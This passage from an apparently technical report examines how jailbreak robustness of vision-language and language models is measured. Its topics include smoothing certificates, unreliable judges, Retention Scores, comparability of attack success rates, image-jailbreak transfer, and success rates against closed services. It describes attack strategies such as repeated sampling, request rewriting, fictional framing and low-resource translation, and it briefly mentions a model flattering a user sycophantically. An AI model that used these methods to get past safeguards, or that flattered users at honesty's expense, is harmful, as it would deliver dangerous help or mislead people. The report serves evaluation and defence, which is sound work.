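In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), Seferis, Wu and colleagues keep a VLM's prompt fixed, add noise to the image and have a judge label each reply harmful or harmless. The vote then has only two categories, so Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies. Seferis and colleagues tested harmful requests on LLaVA 1.6, an open VLM, with Gemma 2 as the judge and σ = 0.5.

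They found that 100 noisy copies gave about half the average radius obtained with 10,000. Their approximation gives a similar figure, 49%. It treats the radius as proportional to 1 − 1.64z/√n, where n is the number of copies and z is about 3.29 at their confidence level. An evaluator who accepts the smaller radius could make a hundredth of the calls. Some requests got no certificate because most of the replies were harmful.

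The guarantee is that most replies to noisy versions of the image will be harmless. An ordinary user gets one reply to one image, and that reply could still be harmful. Seferis and colleagues note that their smoothed system returns a verdict of harmful or harmless instead of the answer the original VLM would give.

The guarantee also depends on the judge. Seferis and colleagues argue that the radius remains valid as long as the judge's error rate is below 50%, but they assume that the judge is as likely to pass a harmful reply as to reject a harmless one. Suppose that only 30% of replies are harmless, and that the judge passes 40% of the harmful ones but never rejects a harmless one. It will label 58% of all replies harmless, and the method will wrongly certify that most replies are harmless.

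### Changing the image and the text together

Seferis and colleagues certify only changes to the image, but an attacker can also change the prompt. Separate guarantees for image and text do not imply a joint one. Suppose a filter flags a harmful input in 90% of noisy copies, and the permitted changes to the image and to the text can each lower this to 55%. Neither change alone defeats a majority vote, but together they might lower the rate to 20%. For the same reason, a valid Retention-I and a valid Retention-T would not protect a service against an attacker who changed both image and text.

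*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives a joint certificate for images and text by adding Gaussian noise to the image and randomly replacing words or word pieces in the text. The paper applies it to LLaVA-Guard, an open safety filter, on memes whose picture and text were each harmless alone but harmful together. The certificate guarantees that an attacker cannot make the smoothed filter pass a harmful input it would otherwise flag, but it does not cover what a VLM would write.

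On 100 memes for which at least one method gave a useful certificate, the average certified image radius was 3.99 for image changes alone and 3.76 when the attacker could also append one token. Each joint certificate used 10,000 noisy copies and took about 500 seconds on one H100, a high-end AI processor.

These radii look large compared with the earlier ones partly because the filter flags an input whenever the probability of an "unsafe" verdict on a noisy copy exceeds 0.0046%, instead of using a majority vote. With σ = 1, an input judged unsafe in exactly half of its noisy copies has an image radius of zero under a majority vote but 3.91 under this rule. The low threshold makes an unsafe input harder to disguise, but it also makes the filter more likely to flag harmless inputs. Applying the threshold reliably would also take a lot of computation, because an input at the threshold is judged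 unsafe in only about one in 21,700 noisy copies.

The text guarantee is much narrower. It covered about three appended tokens on average, and almost nothing could be certified with five or more. When the attacker could insert or replace tokens anywhere in the prompt, the average fell to 0.33 tokens. Delattre and colleagues attribute this to the prompts themselves, since changing one or two tokens often switches the filter's decision.

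## The judge that turns responses into numbers

Testers calculate both the Retention Score and the attack success rate from a judge's ratings, so errors in the ratings carry over into the results. Li and colleagues used three kinds of judge in the same study: a toxicity classifier, a language model with a written policy, and a list of refusal phrases.

### What each judge takes in and returns

The toxicity scores in the image tests, which range from 0 to 1, come from Perspective, a classifier launched in 2017 by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Perspective does not receive the prompt or the image, so it cannot detect when a polite response grants a dangerous request. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that it also scores only the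 first 501 characters of a text. The score will therefore probably not reflect abuse that begins in the third paragraph of a long response.

Jigsaw normalised the score on a collection in which half the texts were toxic. Real collections are rarely split so evenly, so the score usually differs from the probability that a text is toxic. If the score were perfectly accurate for an even split, a text scoring 0.9 in such a collection would have a 90% chance of being toxic. But if only 2% of a service's responses were toxic, a response with the same score would have about a 16% chance. Li and colleagues' formula nevertheless treats the score as a probability.

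The language model, Llama, receives a usage policy, the user's request, the VLM's response and the rules for its 1-to-5 scale, but not the image. It has to analyse the response in writing before scoring it. Because it has the request, it can recognise harmful help however politely the VLM words it.

The phrase list is the crudest of the three. A program searches the response for 28 phrases, such as "I cannot" and "My apologies", and counts the attack as successful if it finds none.

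Li and colleagues used Perspective to rate the responses for both Retention-I and the success rate of the image attacks. For Retention-T, they switched to the Llama judge because they found Perspective "suboptimal" for harmful instructions. The switch makes sense because an answer can help with a crime and still be polite. But they measured the success of their text attacks with the phrase list, so Retention-T and the success rate they compare it with use different definitions of failure.

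Suppose a user asks for an email that tricks a colleague into revealing a password. The table shows how the judges would probably rate two invented responses.

| Judge | "Sorry for the short notice. Your account closes tonight unless you reply with your password." | "No. Only a pathetic idiot would try that." |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | Low toxicity: safe | High toxicity: failure |
| Language model with a policy | 5, full compliance: failure | 1, refusal: safe |
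| Phrase list | Contains "Sorry": safe | Contains no listed phrase: failure |

Only the language model gets both right. The phrase list also includes "Hello!" and "As an", so a harmful email containing "Hello!" counts as a refusal, as does any response containing "As an example".

### The same texts with new scores

Perspective is itself a closed service, and Jigsaw has retrained it without giving users version numbers or a full record of changes. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon and colleagues measured the effect by rescoring old texts, starting with RealToxicityPrompts, which supplied the sentence openings for Li and colleagues' image tests. Its creators had scored it with Perspective before September 2020. In the February 2023 rescoring, the number of prompts rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%, although the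 paper reports 49%.

The prompts' average toxicity score fell from 0.29 to 0.19, although the prompts had not changed. If the average score of a VLM's responses also fell by 0.10, with no response above 0.5, its Retention-I would rise by 0.25, a fifth of the maximum score, entirely because of the judge.

Rescoring also changed rankings. HELM, a public benchmark of language models, kept the toxicity scores each model had received when it was added. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored responses of all 37 models in April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old. The share of toxic responses changed for 13 models. This led to 24 changes of rank, because a model's rank can change when other models' scores do. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd.

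New scores were usually lower than old ones. A researcher who scores a new model today and copies an older model's score from a published paper will therefore tend to find an improvement even if the two models are equally toxic.

### The closure of Perspective

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Eighteen are critiques. Of the other 223, 83 test Perspective against other classifiers, 50 use it to study online discussion, 29 use it to filter training data and 61 use it to evaluate language models.

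The last two uses can interact when a developer removes everything Perspective flags from the training data and a tester then rates the trained model with Perspective. If Perspective wrongly flags harmless text in a dialect, the developer will remove that text, and the tester will not see the mistake in the scores. Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that Perspective disproportionately flags African-American English and reclaimed slurs. Perspective can also miss abuse in other languages. In one comparison, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

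Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective will remain active until December 31, 2026, and offers no direct help with migration. After that date, nobody outside Jigsaw will be able to check an old score or rate a new response on the same scale. A researcher could repeat Li and colleagues' image test with another judge, but a different result might come from the judge rather than the VLM.

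Hartmann and colleagues have released an archive of Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. It contains identifiers and scores but not the texts, which users must obtain from the original datasets. Someone who builds a replacement can run it on those texts and see where it differs from Perspective. This gives only a rough link to earlier studies, because they may have used a different version of the classifier.

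The existing substitutes for Perspective also have problems. Detoxify, an open classifier, was trained on data that Jigsaw published, so it reproduces much of Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but Hartmann and colleagues note that the model behind its name can change, as Perspective's did.

### How often language-model judges err

Many evaluators now use language models as judges, and some checks against human labels look reassuring. For *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), three experts labelled 100 responses, about half of them jailbreaks, and GPT-4 matched the majority label on 88%. In *EviSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for VLMs, a GPT-5.4 judge agreed with human annotators on 92.5% of 200 records. The judge received a reference annotation of each scenario but not the image.

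*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports far worse results. Its researchers attacked four open language models with 100 harmful requests and five methods, then screened the responses with an automatic judge. People labelled 6,642 responses that it had flagged, and found 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless. Four other safety judges rated a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, and did little better than guessing. Averaging their scores didn't help. On some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

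Much of the contrast comes from how the researchers chose the responses. The labellers saw few obvious refusals, which almost any judge gets right. If 900 of 1,000 responses are plain refusals and 100 are doubtful, a judge that labels every refusal correctly but only 55 of the doubtful responses is 95.5% accurate. Yet the attack success rate depends on those 100 doubtful responses, where the judge is close to useless. High overall agreement with people is therefore weak evidence that a measured success rate is accurate.

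A judge's errors can also all go in the same direction. *Reading Scene States* (2026), a VLM study, compared a GPT-4o-mini judge with a human majority on 50 responses and found that they agreed on 46 (92%). The success rate was 72% by the judge's labels and 80% by the human majority's, a difference of four responses. All four disagreements must therefore have been responses that the human majority labeled harmful and the judge did not.

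Images also make judging harder, because a question such as "May I drink this?" can be harmless or dangerous depending on the picture. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (Noe, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges with human ratings of 400 responses to such prompts. It varied whether the judge received the image and whether it received a human-written reference answer. In the table, precision is the share of flagged responses that people also considered unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe responses that the judge flagged. The last column is recall divided by precision.

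| Judge | Image | Reference answer | Precision | Recall | Responses flagged per 100 unsafe ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | No | 0.58 | 0.32 | 55 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | Yes | 0.56 | 0.48 | 86 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | No | No | 0.45 | 0.28 | 62 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | No | Yes | 0.44 | 0.51 | 116 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | No | 0.45 | 0.34 | 76 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | Yes | 0.30 | 0.70 | 233 |
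| GPT-4o | No | No | 0.37 | 0.24 | 65 |
| GPT-4o | No | Yes | 0.32 | 0.60 | 188 |

Without a reference answer, both judges missed about two thirds or more of the unsafe responses. Reference answers helped them find more, but GPT-4o also began to flag safe replies, such as a curt "no", for being shorter than the reference. Given the same image, the same judge could therefore make the VLMs look safer than they were or more than twice as dangerous, depending on the rest of its prompt.

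Tan, Hu and Lee (2026), in *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, checked automatic judges against human labels on 2,869 VLM responses. The judges were fairly reliable on clearly harmful content. On sensitive but benign material, a majority vote of the judges had a false-positive rate of 23.4% and a false-negative rate of 42.2%. If those rates applied to all of a service's responses, a true harmful-response rate of 10% would be measured as 27%, and a true rate of 60% as 44%. Two services with those true rates would still be ranked correctly, but the measured gap between them would be 17 points instead of 50.

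*UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark of multimodal models, reports much better agreement between judges and people, possibly because it compares average ratings instead of individual verdicts. Across 20 combinations of model and task, the average ratings from a panel of three judges correlated with those from people at 0.962, and the rankings matched. If a judge makes similar errors on all services, its averages can rank them correctly but still misstate how often each one fails.

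Noe and colleagues found that, on a five-point scale, GPT-4o rated the responses of GPT-5, also an OpenAI model, 0.85 points safer than people did. It rated two of the other four models more harshly than people did. An evaluator comparing OpenAI's service with a competitor's should therefore not use an OpenAI model as the only judge.

### Refusal and severity

A judge can correctly record whether a model refused and still miss how bad the response was. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, tested eight Gemini variants with 350 prompts meant to draw out sycophancy, which is flattery or agreement at the expense of honesty. A Gemini judge rated 8,830 responses from 1 to 5 for sycophancy and, separately, for refusal. Keough reduced the refusal ratings to "refused" or "complied", and this binary label explained only 29% of the variance in the severity of sycophancy.

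Reducing the scale to two categories accounts for little of the gap, since no formula based on the full refusal scale could explain more than 35%. The gap exists mainly because refusal and sycophancy are different things. One user claimed to have invented a colour called "Blellow" and asked for praise, and the model called the user a visionary. The judge gave this response the maximum sycophancy score, but it still passed because the request contained nothing harmful to refuse.

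The 71% figure applies to sycophancy and does not estimate how much a refusal verdict misses in jailbreak tests. But the phrase list has a similar limitation, because it counts a vague hint and a complete set of instructions as equally successful attacks.

### Keeping scores comparable and correcting them

An evaluator can stop a judge from changing by saving a copy of an open-weight model and running it locally. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* uses the open model Llama Guard instead of GPT-4, partly so that others can reproduce its results. GPT-4 agreed with the experts more often, but Llama Guard had the lowest false-positive rate.

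The judge's instructions need a version too, as the effect of reference answers on GPT-4o shows. *MUSE* (2026), a platform for multimodal safety tests, identifies its judge as gpt-5.2 with prompt 2ed5255. In Keough's audit, by contrast, one program could switch to an older Gemini judge when it ran out of quota, and the released data do not show which model rated which response. Keeping the same version makes results comparable but does not correct the judge's mistakes.

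Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the responses along with their scores and the date of scoring. Anyone can then rate old and new responses with the same judge, even after the tested service has changed or disappeared. For a VLM, the published data should also include the images and any error codes, because a judge may need the image and cannot rate a response that a filter blocked. Until December 31, 2026, researchers with stored responses can rate them with both Perspective and its replacement to compare the two scales.

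For benchmarks that keep adding models, Pozzobon and colleagues propose a control set, a fixed group of texts that the operator rescores each time a model joins. A shift in these scores beyond the judge's usual random variation means that the judge has changed, and the operator should rescore every earlier model. Comparing the scores text by text is best, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. In RealToxicityPrompts, 232 prompts went from non-toxic to toxic when rescored, while about 10,000 went the other way.

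A control set can show that the judge has changed, but people have to label a sample to check whether its ratings were right to begin with. *A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes multiplying the attack success rate by the judge's precision. If the measured rate is 60% and people confirm half of the successes they check, the corrected rate is 30%. The paper also advises collecting several flagged responses to each request before counting the request as broken. If each flagged response has a 22% chance of being truly harmful, roughly the share in the paper's labelled data, and the chances are independent, there is a 71% chance that at least one of five is harmful.

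Multiplying by precision removes false alarms but doesn't add the harmful responses that the judge missed. To estimate those, people must also label some of the responses that the judge passed. The evaluator can then correct for both kinds of error:

true rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate)

Correcting for Tan and colleagues' error rates reduces a reported rate of 26.8% to 10%. If the evaluator had estimated the false-positive rate at 20% instead of 23.4%, the corrected rate would have been 18%. Small samples can't distinguish error rates this close. For example, 92% agreement on 50 responses is compatible with true agreement of about 81% to 97%.

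Human labels are also uncertain where the line between harmful and harmless is unclear. *MUSE* measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was only 0.56 between two people labeling whether a response fully complied with a harmful request, and 0.61 between the judge and the human labels on a larger sample.

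## Whether cheap scores predict attack success

Without a valid certificate, using a cheap score is justified only if systems that score better also resist real attacks better. The strongest image attacks require access to the model's weights, so most of the evidence comes from open models.

### The Retention Score on three open models

Li and colleagues compared their score with attacks on MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, three open VLMs whose language models have 13 billion parameters. For images, they used their gradient-based attack. For text, they sent the VLMs prompts that an automatic search had tuned for text-only language models.

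| Model | Retention-I | ASR, image attack | Retention-T | ASR, text attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.577 | 42.5% | 0.207 | 46.1% |
| InstructBLIP | 0.513 | 50.0% | 0.164 | 84.5% |
| LLaVA | 0.243 | 58.4% | 0.342 | 9.4% |

In both tests, models with higher scores had lower ASRs. Scores would put three models in the right order by chance one time in six, so each result is weak evidence alone. Together they are more convincing, because LLaVA ranked last against images and first against text, and the scores ranked it the same way both times. If the two tests were independent, both orders would be right by chance one time in 36.

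A further comparison adds some support. Li and colleagues repeated the text test on the plain language model behind each VLM, and gave the VLMs a picture of random noise to go with the prompts. They published only the differences. If the ASR differences are percentage points, as they appear to be, subtraction gives these values:

| Model | Retention-T, text-only | Retention-T, VLM | ASR, text-only | ASR, VLM |
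|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.209 | 0.207 | 46.3% | 46.1% |
| InstructBLIP | 0.330 | 0.164 | 28.6% | 84.5% |
| LLaVA | 0.429 | 0.342 | 1.0% | 9.4% |

Ranking the six systems by score gives the same order as ranking them by ASR, except for MiniGPT-4 and its own language model, whose ASRs are 0.2 points apart. Two of the three models became easier to attack after gaining vision. Li and colleagues suggest that MiniGPT-4 did not because its developers left the language model unchanged and trained only a connecting layer. But freezing the language model is not enough to prevent the increase, since InstructBLIP's was also frozen and its ASR tripled.

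The scores do not translate into attack success rates (ASR). A Retention-I of 0.577 went with an ASR of 42.5%, while a much lower Retention-T of 0.342 went with 9.4%. Results from three weak open models also provide little evidence about a strong closed one. GPT-4V's Retention-I of 1.206 is more than twice the highest model average in this check, and nobody has shown how often an attack would succeed at that level.

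The image test also lacks a baseline, because Li and colleagues give no toxicity rate for unaltered faces. LLaVA's Retention-I corresponds to an average clipped margin of 0.19. The average could be this low because about four fifths of its responses to ordinary faces were already toxic, or because most were non-toxic but close to the threshold. In the first case, the attack added nothing, since only 58% of responses were toxic under attack. Li and colleagues also used the same judge and the same source of prompts for the score and the attack, so some of the agreement between the two may only reflect how toxic each model was before the attack.

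### Four groups of faces

Li and colleagues also published the image results by group of faces, which allows a check within each model:

| Faces | MiniGPT-4: score, ASR | InstructBLIP: score, ASR | LLaVA: score, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 0.612, 40.9% | 0.504, 49.7% | 0.287, 58.9% |
| Old | 0.592, 43.3% | 0.565, 47.8% | 0.264, 64.7% |
| Woman | 0.562, 42.1% | 0.486, 52.0% | 0.226, 57.7% |
| Man | 0.544, 42.6% | 0.497, 50.4% | 0.197, 52.2% |

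Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. For n items it is

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. For LLaVA, the score ranks the groups young, old, woman, man from most to least robust. The attack ranks them man, woman, young, old. The differences in rank are 2, 2, 1 and 3, their squares add up to 18, and ρ is 1 − 108/60 = −0.8. The same calculation gives 0.4 for MiniGPT-4 and 1 for InstructBLIP.

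MiniGPT-4's result may be noise, because its four ASRs span only 2.3 points. LLaVA's span 12.5 points, and there the score predicted the wrong direction. Men's faces had the lowest score, which should mean the highest ASR, but they had the lowest ASR. The score can also fail when comparing groups on different models. InstructBLIP with old faces scored slightly higher than MiniGPT-4 with women's faces, yet its ASR was almost six points higher. The score did separate the three models on average, but it can't safely be used to claim that a service is more robust for one group of people than for another.

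### GREAT Score on classifiers and face services

The older GREAT Score has had a larger test. Li and colleagues applied it to 17 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten categories. They compared its ranking with that of RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks classifiers by accuracy under a set of strong attacks called AutoAttack. They also ran AutoAttack on the generated images used for the score.

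| Rankings compared | Correlation before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| GREAT Score and RobustBench | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| GREAT Score and AutoAttack on generated images | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| RobustBench and AutoAttack on generated images | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The scores printed in the paper give slightly lower values before calibration, 0.62 and 0.32. Even the published 0.37 is a value that two unrelated rankings of 17 classifiers would match or exceed, in either direction, about one time in seven. The score and the attack used the same pictures in this comparison, so a difference in test data is unlikely to explain the weak agreement. However, the third row shows that AutoAttack's rankings on different pictures do not fully agree, so no proxy can be expected to match every attack ranking perfectly.

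Li and colleagues calibrated the score by rescaling the classifiers' confidence values. They searched from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.00001 for the setting that made the score's ranking agree best with the results of another attack on the same 17 classifiers. An evaluator would therefore have to attack every system being ranked before calibrating the score, and would also need each system's raw outputs, which a closed VLM does not return. The uncalibrated figures are therefore the better guide to what an outsider could expect.

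On five ImageNet classifiers, the uncalibrated score had a correlation of 0.8 with RobustBench. Unrelated rankings of five items correlate at least this strongly one time in 15.

Li and colleagues tested DEEPFACE, one of the six commercial face-analysis services, with an attack that used only the service's outputs and was limited to 100 queries per image.

| Faces | GREAT Score | Accuracy under attack |
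|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.979 | 84.4% |
| Without glasses | 0.969 | 89.0% |
| Young | 0.774 | 72.6% |
| With glasses | 0.763 | 65.8% |

The score correctly predicted that the service would hold up better on old faces than on young ones, and better without glasses than with them. When all four groups are ranked together, the score puts the top two in the wrong order. This evidence comes from an attack that needed no weights, but it compares groups within one service, so it doesn't show whether the score ranked the six services correctly. The attack could also use the probabilities that a face service returns to see whether each change helped, whereas a VLM's text gives much less guidance.

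### Plain harmful prompts

A simpler proxy is to send undisguised harmful requests and count how many the model answers. In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) tested this on 33 open text-only models with 300 requests. For comparison, they ran six attack methods that together produced 727 versions of each request, and counted an attack as successful if any version of the request worked. The full comparison took more than seven million attempts.

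Plain prompts ranked the models well across families, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94. Kendall's tau was 0.83, which means they put roughly 92% of model pairs in the right order. Two proxies that interfere more with the model did less well, with Spearman correlations of 0.79 and 0.90. One writes the beginning of the model's answer for it, and the other alters its internal representation of the request.

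But plain prompts predicted the level of the ASR poorly. Most models answered fewer than 5% of them, except for models that the attacks broke almost every time. Two models can therefore both answer almost no plain prompts and still have very different ASRs. Among variants of one Llama 3 model, the linear correlation between the ASR and the rate of answering plain prompts was only 0.62.

Failure rates near zero also take many prompts to tell apart. If a model answers 1% of plain harmful requests, a tester who sends 50 has a 61% chance of seeing no failure, and one who sends 300 has a 5% chance. At a rate of 0.1%, it takes about 3,000 requests to bring that chance down to 5%. Beyer and colleagues found that plain prompts became the best proxy for ranking at about 50 requests, and they expect that number to rise as models become more robust.

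The 0.94 may not carry over to closed VLMs. The models tested had fewer than about 10 billion parameters and took no images. Some were very weak and others had extra safety training, which made them easier to rank than a few well-defended services would be. A closed service may also have an input filter, which will usually catch an open request for harm more easily than a disguised one. The requests came from AdvBench, which is public, so a developer can train a model to refuse them without making it much harder to attack. In either case, the plain-prompt rate would fall to zero while the ASR stayed the same.

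A score that recognises harmful requests well can still fail to predict which attacks will work. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) examined scores for harmful intent computed from a model's internal activity, and found that scores that detected it well could still rank successful attacks below failed ones. One possible explanation is that an attack works by making a harmful request look harmless, which also lowers its score.

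### When attack success rates can be compared

All of these tests use the ASR as the reference measure. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many comparisons of ASRs mean little, and gives two conditions that together make a comparison sound. The underlying quantities must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each ASR must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity).

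The first condition often fails because researchers allow different numbers of attempts. One study reported an ASR of 89% for its own attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for a rival. The researchers had picked the most promising of 392 responses to each request for their own attack, but used a single response for the rival. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing the two-year survival rate under one medical treatment with the three-year rate under another.

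If each attempt has the same chance p of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Attempts k | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 392 | 98.1% | 32.4% |
| 727 | 99.9% | 51.7% |

Suppose one tester makes 50 attempts per request on the weaker service, where p is 0.01, and another makes 727 on the stronger one. The reported ASRs will be about 40% and 52%, so the service that is ten times harder to break will look less robust.

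Matching the number of attempts solves only part of the problem, because p varies between requests. Two services that each fail on 1% of single attempts can have very different ASRs after 100 attempts per request. The ASR reaches 63% for a service with a 1% chance of failing on every request, but stays at 1% for a service that always fails on one request in a hundred and never on the rest. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this in Llama 2. Raising the randomness of the output left the single-attempt ASR at about 20% over most of the range of settings, but the ASR over 49 attempts rose because more requests gained a small chance of success.

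Researchers have tried to predict the ASR at large k from a smaller test. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) does this by assuming that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), which ran about 10,000 attempts on open models, found that the ASR does not follow the fixed power law that earlier work had supposed. A tester who extends a curve from 50 attempts to 10,000 therefore relies heavily on its assumed shape.

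Repeating an unaltered request can work about as well as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with the randomness set high, and got at least one success on 83% of them. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on this model and many stayed below 60%, although the two studies' judges were not identical. An attack that gets 50 attempts should therefore have to outperform sending the unaltered request 50 times.

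Repeated attempts can succeed without high sampling randomness. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 plain requests to the same model 100 times each at the default temperature of a popular program for running open models. After one attempt each, none of the requests had succeeded. After 100, a language-model judge rated 50% of them successful, and an informal check by hand put the figure at about 42%.

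Changing the budget can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. An attack that rewrites requests had an ASR of 64% with up to 25 responses per request, while a fictional-scenario attack had an ASR of 32% with one. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each attack at most five responses per request, the rewriting attack fell to 16% and the fictional-scenario attack rose to 66%. They also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change. They recommend publishing a curve of success against budget instead of a single rate.

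The attack success rate also depends on how repeated attempts are counted. Counting a request as broken if *at least one* attempt succeeds suits an attacker who needs a single harmful answer. *The Great Pretender* (2026) also uses a stricter rule, which counts a request as broken only if *every* attempt succeeds, to measure how dependable an attack is. More attempts can only raise the first rate and lower the second. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.5, the rates after ten attempts are 99.9% and 0.1%.

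*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) estimates how likely a model that refused a request was to give a harmful answer instead. The estimate uses the probabilities of the model's possible continuations, so the request doesn't have to be repeated. It distinguishes between models with the same ASR, and it correlated with attack success over 100 sampled answers. It would be an attractive proxy for attack success on closed services if they still returned these probabilities.

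A measurement can be invalid because of the requests it uses. In the earlier study of 17 jailbreaks, one of the supposedly harmful requests asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the study's ten requests about political activities and found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, arguably in seven and not in two. A model that answers such requests gets a high ASR for being useful. Judges can also bias a comparison if they make more mistakes on one system's responses than on another's.

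By these standards, the image test of the Retention Score was a reasonable comparison, since all three models faced the same kind of attack with the same limit and judge. The text test is less reliable because its ASR came from the list of refusal phrases. Nguyen and colleagues used a similar list on eight attacks, and one that translates requests into rarely used languages had the highest ASR, at 96.0%. When a language model judged the responses, the same attack had the lowest ASR, at 2.7%. Many of the final answers only translated the request back into English. InstructBLIP's 84.5% may likewise include responses that neither refused nor helped, so the agreement between the Retention Score and ASR in the text test is weak support for the score.

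### What a failed transfer test says

Text attacks built on open models have often worked on closed ones too. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 open VLMs and found that image attacks mostly fail to transfer. An image optimised against one model always jailbroke that model in fewer than 500 steps, but it had almost no effect on other models, even those that shared a vision component or a language model with the first. An image optimised against eight models at once jailbroke all eight but still failed on models outside the group.

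Attack images transferred only between near-copies. When two models started from the same initial state and one had extra training data, an image built on one raised the other's rating for harmful help from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The model it was built on reached about 87.5%. When Schaeffer and colleagues built images using eight close relatives of the target, the images worked almost as well as a direct attack. One close relative resisted even these images. It differed in having an extra training stage for the part that connects vision to language, which suggests that this connection matters a great deal.

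For the same models, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) created text jailbreaks that did transfer between VLMs from the same family, in some cases with an ASR of up to 100%. Its explanation is that all the models receive the same words, whereas each converts an image into its own internal representation, so an image attack is closer to tampering with one model's internals.

A failed image transfer is therefore almost no evidence that a closed service is robust. Every model in Schaeffer and colleagues' study was easy to jailbreak directly, yet nearly every transfer failed. Suppose a tester thinks a service is equally likely to be vulnerable or robust to direct image attacks, and that a transferred image would work on 5% of vulnerable services and on no robust ones. One failed transfer then lowers the probability that the service is vulnerable from 50% to 48.7%, while a successful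 one would show that it is vulnerable.

Schaeffer and colleagues stressed that they did not claim such attacks were impossible, and *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) has since reported images that transfer across models. As these attacks improve, a failed test will become more informative, and it will become clear that earlier tests failed because the attacks were weak.

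### Current attack results for closed services

Testers can attack closed services directly if the attacks don't need gradients. *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 VLMs on 16,320 cases each. The cases combine 272 harmful aims with six ways of framing the request, five kinds of image and two ways of delivering the instruction (as text or as writing inside a picture). GPT-5 judged the responses.

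| Service | Average ASR |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 35.8% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 42.6% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 62.0% |
| GLM-4.6V | 78.4% |

The range is so wide that small judging errors probably do not change the broad order, though GPT-5's first place deserves some caution because GPT-5 was also the judge. These rates count single cases, but an attacker who wants one particular kind of help can try all 60 variants. GPT-5's published rates imply 346 successes in total, and no aim succeeded in more than eight of its 60 variants. GPT-5 therefore gave harmful help at least once on between 48 and 193 of the 272 aims, or 18% to 71%.

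The results also suggest that a cheap score should vary the framing of the text and the context an image gives the request. On average across the models, adding a blank, noisy or nature picture raised the ASR by at most 2.2 points over no image. Images that gave the request a relevant context raised it by 8 to 13 points, and authorisation documents raised it most. The framing of the text mattered more than either, with a gap of over 40 points between the most and least successful framings. Retention-I varies ordinary faces and keeps the text fixed, so it tests changes that seem to have little effect on the ASR. The small effect of a noise image also suggests that InstructBLIP's loss of robustness in the text-only comparison came from its design or training, not from the noise picture sent with each prompt.

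*PHANTOM* (2026) sent two sets of 1,100 attacks to several closed services. On the first set, the attack success rate was 7.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, 43.6% for Opus 4.7 and 38.7% for Opus 4.8. On the second, it was 8.8%, 32.6% and 26.1%. Opus 4.6 was far more robust than its two successors on both sets, so a score checked against attacks on one version could be badly misleading for the next.

Evaluators could use results like these to test a proxy on closed services. They could compute a Retention Score, or a plain-prompt rate, for each of the eight services in Wang and colleagues' benchmark and check whether it ranks them in the same order as their ASRs. The chance of a random ranking matching exactly is one in 40,320 for eight services, compared with one in six for three models.

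## How many queries are needed and what they cost

Running Li and colleagues' image test on the eight services in Wang and colleagues' benchmark would take 64,000 API calls. The number of calls in a test of this kind is a product:

calls = images × prompts × repeats × settings × models

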